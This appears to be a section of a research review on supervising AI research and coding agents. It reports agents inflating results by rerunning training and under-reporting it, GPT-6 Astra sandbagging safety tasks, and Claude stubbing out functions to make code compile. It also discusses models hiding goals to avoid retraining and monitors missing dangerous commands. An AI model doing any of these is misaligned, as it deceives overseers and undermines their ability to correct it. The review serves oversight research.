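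Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found almost the opposite weakness in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Few human researchers would pick better questions than a leader in their field either.

Neither test was about alignment. The closest evidence on alignment is the test by Baig and colleagues, where Claude Fable 5 agreed with researchers' choices between safety proposals less often than other researchers did. A director's judgement about which project to back may therefore still add something, although experienced directors often disagree about this.

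### Tests on ordinary research work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff assessed six models by the criteria they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Every submission would have needed revision or rejection if a person had handed it in.

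The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

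A competent supervisor could have corrected this without being able to do the whole project herself. She would only have needed to ask why so many answers were missing and have the agent repeat those runs with a higher limit. But if the report had included only the conclusion that the tested models often failed, she might not have known to ask.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer models on Epoch's tasks. None of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general benchmarks. A director who chose a model by its rank on that index would still have to check whether it could do her work.

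Epoch's other test had a clear score, and the agents still did badly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new way of training a model. Epoch compared the results with those of a recent human paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the paper's improvement, after allowing for how much the method slowed training, and apparently did so by adapting earlier work. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

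Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to benefit from lucky scores, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them. Both write-ups described the new mechanisms in detail but barely acknowledged that the mechanisms had little effect or came from existing work. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of the research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

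### Results by kind of work

| Study | What people set in advance | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Problem, data and score | Two researchers tuning known methods | 0.97 of the gap recovered, against 0.23 |
| Chen and colleagues | Failures, benchmarks and rules | Best untested human idea | Agents ahead on all seven failures |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Problem and score | Best expert on each task | Best model 2.3 times as efficient |
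| Owen and Bye | Goal and score | A successful published paper | At most 15 per cent of the improvement |
| Hong | Tasks and marking criteria | Work expected of an employee | No model met the standard |

Cotton-Barratt's division of alignment work into empirical, conceptual and direct work explains much of this pattern. The agents did best at empirical research towards a target somebody else had defined. They were weaker at defining the target, judging proposals and deciding what a result means, which are closer to conceptual research. Epoch's tasks were not alignment research, but alignment researchers also have to decide which findings matter.

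The invention of a training method is the exception, since it was empirical work with a score and the agents still did poorly. The standard was much higher than in Chen and colleagues' study. Epoch compared its agents with a paper it had picked because the method worked, while Chen and colleagues compared theirs with ideas that people had developed in a day and never tried. A shortage of computing time does not explain the poor result. Chen and colleagues' agents made roughly 150 half-hour attempts per failure, or about 75 hours of training, and Epoch allowed 40 times as much. A director should therefore not assume that agents will match the best human research wherever there is a number to improve.

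Cotton-Barratt sees little need for safety researchers to speed up the automation of empirical work, because companies will develop the same skills to make their models more capable. He thinks the prospect of experiments that are easy to run makes it more valuable to specify better what they should measure. The forum post by frmsaul similarly suggests that people spend the time they save studying threats, designing new measures and interpreting surprising results.

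The best evidence on direct alignment work comes from another experiment by Chen and colleagues. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to reduce all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on Petri. Anthropic's full training, which produced the released Opus 4.8, closed 72 per cent.

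People again set the limits, rejecting any solution that made one of the failures significantly worse, made the model more aware of being tested, or caused it to refuse more harmless requests. Petri was an independent check in the main study, but here Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so a high score is weaker evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning.

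Cotton-Barratt imagines a more ambitious version, in which an AI system reflects on its own values and guides its own training. The system would need to care about being aligned and be honest with itself, but its values would not have to be perfect at the start. Somebody would have to decide whether a particular system met those conditions before letting it begin, and they could not settle that with a benchmark.

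### Untested parts of the director's job

Most of these experiments used people as rivals to the agents or as a source of ideas at the start. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts came closest to directing research in the ordinary sense, because they read each result and changed course, but they always had a score to work from. None of the studies compared agents working alone with agents whose director could question interim results, stop a line of work or ask for another control experiment.

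The most important open question is whether directors can catch errors in work that has no benchmark. Wen and colleagues could compare the agents' answers with correct labels, and Owen and Bye could compare an invention with a published one. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than devising them would have. But they had a score to confirm that the methods worked, and they expect agents trained only for results to eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

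Existing records could be used for a partial test of how much a director's knowledge of the work matters. Chen and colleagues know which of their 1,601 methods involved detected cheating. They could give the agents' write-ups to alignment researchers and to experienced managers from other fields, without the monitor's verdicts or the secret benchmark scores, and ask which results to trust. If the researchers did no better than the managers, knowledge of the work would look less important to a director than Wentworth believes. The test would cover only cheating that a monitor had already recognised, and it would provide little evidence about honest mistakes in a conceptual argument.

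Poor work can also be deliberate. According to frmsaul, OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) on safety research tasks. A broad benchmark of safety research could help expose this, because a model that scored well on other research but badly on safety would stand out. However, frmsaul knows of no such benchmark that is large and widely used. A director who receives a mediocre paper on a conceptual question has no score to compare it with, and may reasonably conclude that the question was hard.

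## How people supervise coding agents and teams of agents

Far more people have supervised coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct software) than have directed AI research agents. A programmer can specify the task, approve the agent's plan or individual commands, interrupt it, read samples of its code and test the result. Usage records from the companies that sell coding agents show how often programmers do some of these things.

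Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August of that year and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude in about 59 per cent of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. They handed over tasks that were boring, unimportant or easy to check, and mostly kept design decisions for themselves. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which someone with less experience might have accepted. The employees volunteered and their answers were not anonymous, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. Usage records show people delegating more over time. The longest run of actions Claude took without human input in an average session rose from about 10 to 21 between February and August 2025.

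### Approving and interrupting

People supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had used it for 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. This suggests that, with experience, more people let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving every step. The most common reason for interrupting was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information.

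People examine plans much more critically than commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents but approve 97 per cent of its requests to run a command. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent of all commands.

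Anthropic had a research company test what reviewers miss. The company gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier rather than a person checks commands, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

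Using both checks would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the commands, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone, because the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so people and the classifier apparently tended to miss the same commands.

Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary programmer. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people tire of confirming commands, but he notes that the classifier still missed 11 per cent and wants more independent evidence about its security.

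### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that using agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". When a machine handles the routine cases, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what the machine is doing, but still has to take over in the rare cases that are hardest. They cite research in which experienced programmers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

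They add that fatigue could worsen the problem of training for human approval, because a model trained on tired programmers' approvals may learn to write summaries that people accept without reading the code.

The paper is a position paper with no new data. Much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from people using chatbots for tasks such as writing essays. The rise in interruptions among experienced users and the high rejection rate for plans both count partly against its position. But the users who reached 750 sessions may have been more attentive from the start, and the number of interruptions does not show whether they caught the mistakes that mattered. The decline among Anthropic's testers is better evidence of fatigue within a session than of skills lost over months.

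Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a document to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. Some of Anthropic's engineers said they were losing the ability to judge code, while others said they were learning faster. A few solved problems without Claude to stay in practice.

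Programmers can badly misjudge how agents affect their work. In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on tasks that experienced programmers had chosen from their own projects. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the programmers believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

That result is now out of date. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools, programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, and newly recruited programmers took 4 per cent less. Both estimates were statistically compatible with no effect. They probably understate the benefit, because many programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without it. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people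 believed AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### One engineer and a million lines of code

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before a program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

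He first spent about three hours with Claude deciding how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the decisions as a guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two looked for faults, and another fixed them. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

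Sumner mostly supervised this procedure rather than the code. At one stage, Claude got the code to compile by replacing troublesome functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify other workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, rather than repairing the code by hand. The problem stopped within a few hours.

The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them at 500 lines an hour would take one person about 2,000 hours, or a working year. Sumner compared many passages with the original and checked that the reviewers were catching real differences, but he relied mainly on existing tests. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, a third language, so they could run on both the old and new versions. On Linux they made nearly 1.4 million checks. The tests already contained years of decisions about how Bun should behave, so neither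 he nor Claude had to make those decisions again. He also confirmed that the tests were running and that Claude had not deleted or skipped any.

Every test passed before Sumner accepted the new version, but it still had at least 19 regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. One came from a line that both performed a step and checked that it had worked. The line looked almost the same in Zig and Rust, but Zig always ran it, while Rust left it out of the version built for users, so the step never happened there. A test on the developers' version could not have revealed this. In another case, Claude left in a temporary value that cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

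Reading samples would probably not have found these faults either. If each regression were in a single line and Sumner had read a random 1 per cent of the code, he would have had about a 17 per cent chance of seeing any of the 19. Sampling works better for finding mistakes that an agent repeats, such as the empty functions.

The tests also gave little information about security or about faults nobody had thought to test for. After accepting the code, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and fed Bun's parsers random input 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Claude Code has run on the new version since June 2026, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of Rust files in his own copy. So many people use the program that somebody is likely to notice if an important feature breaks.

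### How many agents one person can oversee

A manager's span of control is the number of people they can manage effectively. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, ask how many AI agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. They give no number because the answer depends on how difficult the task is, how serious a mistake would be, and how reliable the agents and the overseer are. Critical work may justify paying for closer supervision than routine work, with fewer agents per expert.

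The only published figures come from one small group, most of whom ran few agents at once. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. While using Claude Code, six of them averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents running at once, and the seventh averaged about 2.3. The seventh also had the largest estimated time saving, but METR could not tell whether running more agents caused it, and some of the extra work may have had little value. The figures don't measure how many agents a person could manage.

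The number of agents one person can supervise depends on how long each agent works alone and how long its work takes to check. Suppose an agent works alone for 45 minutes and its supervisor then needs 15 minutes to check the result and set the next task. She can keep four agents busy, since each needs 15 minutes of her time every hour. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If her agents worked nine times longer and each check still took 15 minutes, she could oversee 28. But if each check also took nine times longer, she could still oversee only four. With more agents than she could oversee, she would have to leave some idle or, like the overloaded principals in Aghion and Tirole's model, approve work she had not examined.

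Sumner could run 64 copies of Claude because the compiler, the tests and other copies of Claude did most of the checking. His span of control reflects how easily machines could check that particular job more than how much one person can follow.

### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

A supervisor with too many agents to watch can put one of them in charge of the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of Claude agents make the same choices as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

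The agents had to choose between saving money and catching more sepsis cases, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so even a program that treated 27 of them and discharged everyone else would have cost $1,445 per patient.

Teams consisted of a project manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and at most about 5 for two less capable models. In a second task, which involved a tradeoff between the popularity of recommended news articles and the amount of misinformation in them, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A director therefore cannot predict a team's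 behavior from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's behavior on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. Teams that did discover the problem were less likely to try to fix it, because the fault often lay outside an agent's assigned part. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught, and how much of the gain these differences could explain.

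| Arrangement | Estimated gain over the ordinary team | Share of gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any part of it. The manager wrote the safety document, a set of requirements, before dividing up the work. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts. The lead alone gave uneven results on two models, while the lead and document together worked on all five. In the news task, the combination brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of the single agent.

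Several common remedies did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried review by a dedicated partner, by other coders and by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems. In other versions, they told each coder that he or she was personally responsible for the whole program's safety, or required coders to report concerns to the manager. The group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models, but its average gain could have been due to chance.

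The study covers only Claude models, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested the program or ignored a problem. In the news task, diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The practical result is better supported than that explanation, because a lead with a safety document helped in both programming tasks. A similar arrangement with an ethics lead was the most effective remedy when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals.

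### From code to research

The research task most like the Bun port is repeating an experiment whose result people already trust. A director can have an AI research agent rewrite the code for an old experiment and check that it gives the same numbers. She can also test parts of a new experiment, such as by checking that the scoring program gives no marks to a blank answer. But a new experiment has no earlier version to match, and passing such tests does not show that the experiment answers the right question. Tomašev and colleagues use open-ended research as an example of work that is hard to verify, and they say such work requires either highly trusted agents or expensive supervision.

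Faults in research may also stay hidden longer than faults in software. When Bun stored too few filenames, real projects ran into the limit. If a similar fault removed a step from an experiment on deception, the experiment might still produce a plausible number, and nobody would know the correct one.

Reviewing plans carries over more easily to directing alignment research. A director can read a research plan before the agent uses any computing time on it, and programmers often reject plans, which suggests that people are willing to object at this stage. She would still have to compare the plan with a record of what the agent did. To check her own attention, she could have a colleague plant errors in some of the reports she reads, one of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

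Dividing research among agents could leave the same gaps in responsibility as dividing up a program. One agent might prepare the data, another train the model and a third write the paper, with none of them checking whether the benchmark still measured deception. The director could make a lead agent responsible for whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, and allow it to rerun or change any part of the work. Nobody has tested this in alignment research. The lead would have a harder job there than in the sepsis task, where the agents could use labelled patient records to count the cases their program missed.

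## Where the comparison with employees breaks down

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that what economists know about principals and agents should reassure people who worry about very capable AI systems. He was answering a scenario by Paul Christiano in which AI systems become very good at raising whatever people can measure, such as profits, and some come to seek influence. In this scenario, investors who want to do good, for example, have only advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded, and people gradually lose control over where society is going.

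### The dispute over agency costs

Hanson distinguishes two problems with relying on an agent. Agency rents are the extra income an agent can earn because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does. Agency failure means the principal gets less of what she wanted. He thinks both plausibly grow roughly in proportion to the work. If a principal loses a tenth of the value her agent produces, she keeps 90 when the agent produces 100 and 900 when the agent produces 1,000.

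On Hanson's reading, Christiano's scenario requires losses from agency to grow so much faster than value that people end up worse off. He knows of no support for this in the research on agency. Economists have found that agency is harder when more of what agents do is hidden, when results are noisier, when agents are harder to replace and when they can easily coordinate, but have not found that it is harder when agents are smarter. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are still modest. Hanson suspects that a 12-year-old monarch would do better choosing more capable advisers.

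His list of conditions is less reassuring when applied to AI research agents. Copies of one model might coordinate easily, which would make the agency problem harder to manage, although a director can also easily replace one copy with another, which would help.

Christiano answered that he had not predicted unusually large rents. Ordinary rents could let AI systems accumulate wealth and influence, and people would become richer while their share of influence shrank. If total wealth grew from 100 to 1,000 and people's wealth grew from 100 to 300, they would be three times as rich but own only 30 per cent of the total. They would become poorer in absolute terms mainly if a conflict followed.

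He also objected that economists' models make the principal as rational as the agent. If the principal is less able, he expected costs like those of hidden information, because the agent can work out things the principal cannot. The young monarch could also lose from having better advisers if a neighbouring king had them too. Competition between the kingdoms would become too complicated for the monarch to follow, and more and more decisions would have to be left to the advisers.

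Hanson replied that only some information, such as information about an agent's ability and effort, causes agency problems, and that he saw no obvious reason why smarter agents would have much more of it. He added that some models do pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent without producing huge rents. In his view, people who think AI is a special case have to argue for that.

One critic responded with examples of real child monarchs. Edward V of England lost his throne in 1483 to his protector, who became Richard III and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Advisers have also deposed many adult rulers, so these cases would count against Hanson only if children lost their thrones more often, and nobody in the dispute had checked whether they did. The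 cases do show how much a ruler's protection from subordinates depends on institutions. Courts can punish a finance director who steals from a company, but a regent who seizes the throne may control the courts.

### What the economic models assume

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economic research with this dispute in mind and consulted several specialists. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Economists have usually studied the opposite case, such as how a sophisticated company profits from the mistakes of the individuals it deals with. The large literature Hanson cites therefore contains very little about agents smarter than their principals.

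Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Suppose a director rewards an AI research agent for lowering a model's score on a test for deception. She knows of two ways the agent could do this, adding honest examples to the model's training data or removing dishonest ones. Neither does much harm, so an economist who includes only these two actions will find a small agency cost. But the agent could also teach the model to recognise the test, which the director has not thought of. If the economist includes this third action, the agency cost depends almost entirely on how much harm the economist assumes it does. Daniel Garrett, an economist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, suggested that economists have seen little reason to study such cases because this conclusion follows so immediately.

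In a model where the principal knows all the possible actions and how likely they are, she can also refuse to delegate whenever she expects to lose by it. Delegation therefore never leaves her worse off on average, however clever the agent is. This result follows from the model's assumptions, so it is not evidence about a director who may be mistaken about what her AI research agents can do.

Economists also usually assume that somebody will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson think this is plausible for AI systems about as able as people, but not for systems too powerful for any institution to punish. They expect people to stop using AI systems that they cannot hold to an agreement, though people would have to notice the problem in time. In practice, a director is unlikely to sign a contract with an AI research agent. The nearest equivalent is the motives the agent acquires in training,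 and the developer cannot be sure what those are.

These gaps weaken the case on both sides. Small losses in the models do not show that losses to a smarter AI system would be small. But a model that includes a disastrous action the principal has overlooked would not show that disaster is likely either, because the economist who built it assumed the disaster. Carlier and Davidson see reasons why even ordinary rents could rise or fall. Complex, hard-to-monitor tasks should raise them, while competition among easily copied agents should lower them. They think new models could help estimate these rents but could not reveal whether a developer has overlooked a dangerous action.

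Hanson objected that people could make this complaint about any theory, and that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions. Other researchers have found principal-agent theory useful for organising the problem. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies it to AI agents together with the law of agency. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses it for systems in which one AI agent assigns work to others that may have goals of their own. A director can use the theory to decide where to look for trouble, but she has to study the AI systems to learn how much to expect.

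### Values, pay and punishment

A director with a similar background can guess a good deal about an employee's values, which come from family, schooling and often a profession. An AI research agent's values come instead from training that may work in one setting and fail in another, as the experiments on character training found.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, considers most current models fairly well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he worries more about training models to pursue long-term goals in the world, such as running a business. Such training rewards gaining resources and influence. A model that acquired long-term goals of its own as a result would have a reason to appear aligned, so that further training would not change those goals. At the beginning of 2024 he gave this a 20 to 25 per cent chance of becoming a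 catastrophic problem. Nearly two years later it was still his greatest concern, although developers had not yet done enough of this training to test the prediction.

The same possibility weakens punishment. An AI research agent has no money or career to lose, so neither dismissal nor a lawsuit would deter it. Its developer can threaten to retrain or retire it, but will probably replace it within months however well it behaves. The threat would have no effect on a model without goals of its own, and would give a model with such goals a reason to hide them.

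### Errors that are harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to have more trouble finding errors in research by AI agents than in research by humans, even if none of the agents are scheming. One of their five reasons is that training agents for human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Human researchers also write to please referees, but a referee's verdict on one paper changes a person's habits far less than training changes a model.

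AI research agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the tested model might see the name and realise it is being tested. This would take seconds to fix, but a reviewer used to human work might not think to look for it. Other leaks could be subtler, because models can recognise who wrote a text from clues that people miss. Reviewers should get better at catching such mistakes with experience, since they can search automatically for any they already know about, but a new model may make different ones.

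The volume of research causes further problems. More papers contain more errors, and reviewers have less time for each one. The evidence also becomes harder to combine because any two papers might share a flaw, and the number of pairs rises from 45 for ten papers to 499,500 for 1,000. A director could ask an agent to select the few papers that matter most, but she would then depend on its judgement.

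Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a few new papers that condense a large body of research. Developers would score the new papers by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would have much less to read, but if the original papers shared a mistake, an accurate condensed version would repeat it.

The arguments themselves may become impossible for people to follow, for instance because they rely on concepts people lack or on patterns a model has found in vast amounts of data. This is the most speculative of the five reasons. In late 2025, Hubinger thought people could still understand what models were doing by reading the transcripts, and needed AI's help mainly because there was so much to read.

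### Correlated errors

AI systems share weights, training methods and data, so their errors may be more correlated than people's. Three checkers that each miss 20 per cent of errors will together miss 0.8 per cent if they fail independently, but 20 per cent if they all miss the same ones.

Real models' errors are partly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced 33 per cent. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models.

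Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They warn that as mistakes become harder to detect, people are likely to rely more on AI oversight, while models' mistakes are becoming more alike. Direct comparisons with people are scarcer. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than different people's.

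Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied AI judges that choose the better of two answers. They measured the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, which is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they always err together. They then estimated how many independent judges would provide as much evidence as n correlated ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

For ten judges built from small open models, the average correlation was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The table gives results for other groups on a common set of 400 questions.

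| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six leading and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models in the second row come from different companies, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If two checkers each miss 20 per cent of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.56, both will miss about 13 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if they were independent. Adding small models to the leading ones doubled the amount of independent evidence, but the majority vote of the three leading models alone was still the most accurate. A director therefore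 has to weigh a checker's independence against its accuracy.

An average correlation can also mislead her. When Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers so that one group of judges was wrong together, the average correlation between all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the judges looked more independent even though their majority verdicts had become less reliable. She would do better to check which judges fail together on questions with known answers. All these judges compared ordinary chatbot responses, so their correlations could be higher or lower in alignment research.

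Research papers can share errors in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all rely on one theory of how models behave. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50 per cent probability that the model is scheming, and each favourable result is twice as likely if it is not. If the papers are independent, ten favourable results reduce that probability to about 0.1 per cent.

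Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming model would produce the same favourable results as an honest one. The probability of scheming is then about 9 per cent, and a thousand more papers based on the same theory would not reduce it noticeably, even if each were flawless apart from that assumption.

### Rerunning, testing and retraining

A director can also run an AI research agent again from the same starting point. A manager who suspects that an employee agreed with her only to please her cannot erase the meeting from his memory and ask him again. The director can include her opinion in the instructions for 100 runs and leave it out of another 100. If the agent endorses her plan 80 times in the first group and 55 times in the second, the difference of 25 percentage points is a good estimate of how much it defers to her.

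Someone directing an AI researcher can test it on planted errors at a scale no employee would tolerate. An agent that finds 180 of 200 planted errors probably has a true success rate between about 85 and 93 per cent on errors of that kind. A human reviewer who finds nine of ten planted errors could have a true rate from about 60 to 98 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest in which one team uses an AI system to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would show which kinds of error each kind of review misses.

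Hubinger recommends basing tests on records of researchers' real work with models inside AI companies, to make the tests harder for a model to recognise. A model may still notice differences, because tests drawn from past records never quite match future work.

A director who has found a good AI agent can copy it, while the head of a laboratory has to find each trustworthy researcher separately. The director can also have a fault corrected in every copy at once, which no profession can do with its members. But every copy also has any fault that the tests missed, and retraining may remove the signs of a fault without removing the fault.

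Researchers can also look inside a model. Hubinger argues that a more capable model can behave better during a test, but will not clearly be better at keeping the test from showing up in its internal activity. If he is right, that activity could still be informative when the model's behaviour no longer is. A model's written reasoning, which is much easier to read, is becoming a less reliable guide to what the model is doing, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

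These advantages help most with faults the director can describe in advance, such as the agent deferring to her or overlooking a known type of error. They help less with unfamiliar mistakes and with assumptions she shares with the agent, because she does not know what to test for.

### Correcting mistakes later

Firms and sciences can survive bad judgement because they usually have time to correct it. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. Bowkis and colleagues recall that physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. The mistake did little harm in the meantime. A firm can similarly replace a bad head of research after a few poor years.

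A mistaken verdict on a dangerous model may leave no time for correction. Suppose a director wrongly approves 5 per cent of the projects that reach her. If other people catch 95 per cent of those mistakes before they do serious harm, 0.25 per cent of the projects end in serious harm. If they catch only 20 per cent in time, the figure is 4 per cent, although her judgement is no worse. The performance of directors in firms and laboratories therefore partly reflects later correction by others, which the director of a safety assessment may not have.

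Optimists reply that early, weaker systems do allow correction. Hubinger notes that the misaligned behaviour developers have found so far has been easy to detect, because models wrote down their misaligned reasoning and treated invented scenarios as real. Developers could therefore try a remedy, see whether it worked and try again. After Claude models broke into real systems in 2026, Anthropic was still able to investigate and search for other cases.

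Developers can also practise on models they have deliberately made misaligned, which researchers call "model organisms". Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* compares them to the fruit flies that biologists study. Because people know what is wrong with a model organism, they can measure whether a method finds or fixes it. No employer could train a researcher to be dishonest to find out which checks would expose him. Christiano disagrees that useful feedback is hard to get in alignment, and expects that researchers can study reward hacking in the laboratory.

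The comparison breaks down when people can no longer follow what models do. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that many current methods would then be like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He adds that his team worked on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 but made little progress. Hubinger expects that developers will eventually need a training method that works the first time, even though they can't reliably evaluate the result. He thinks the best evidence for such a method will probably come from testing it first on model organisms, although these may differ from models that become misaligned in other ways.

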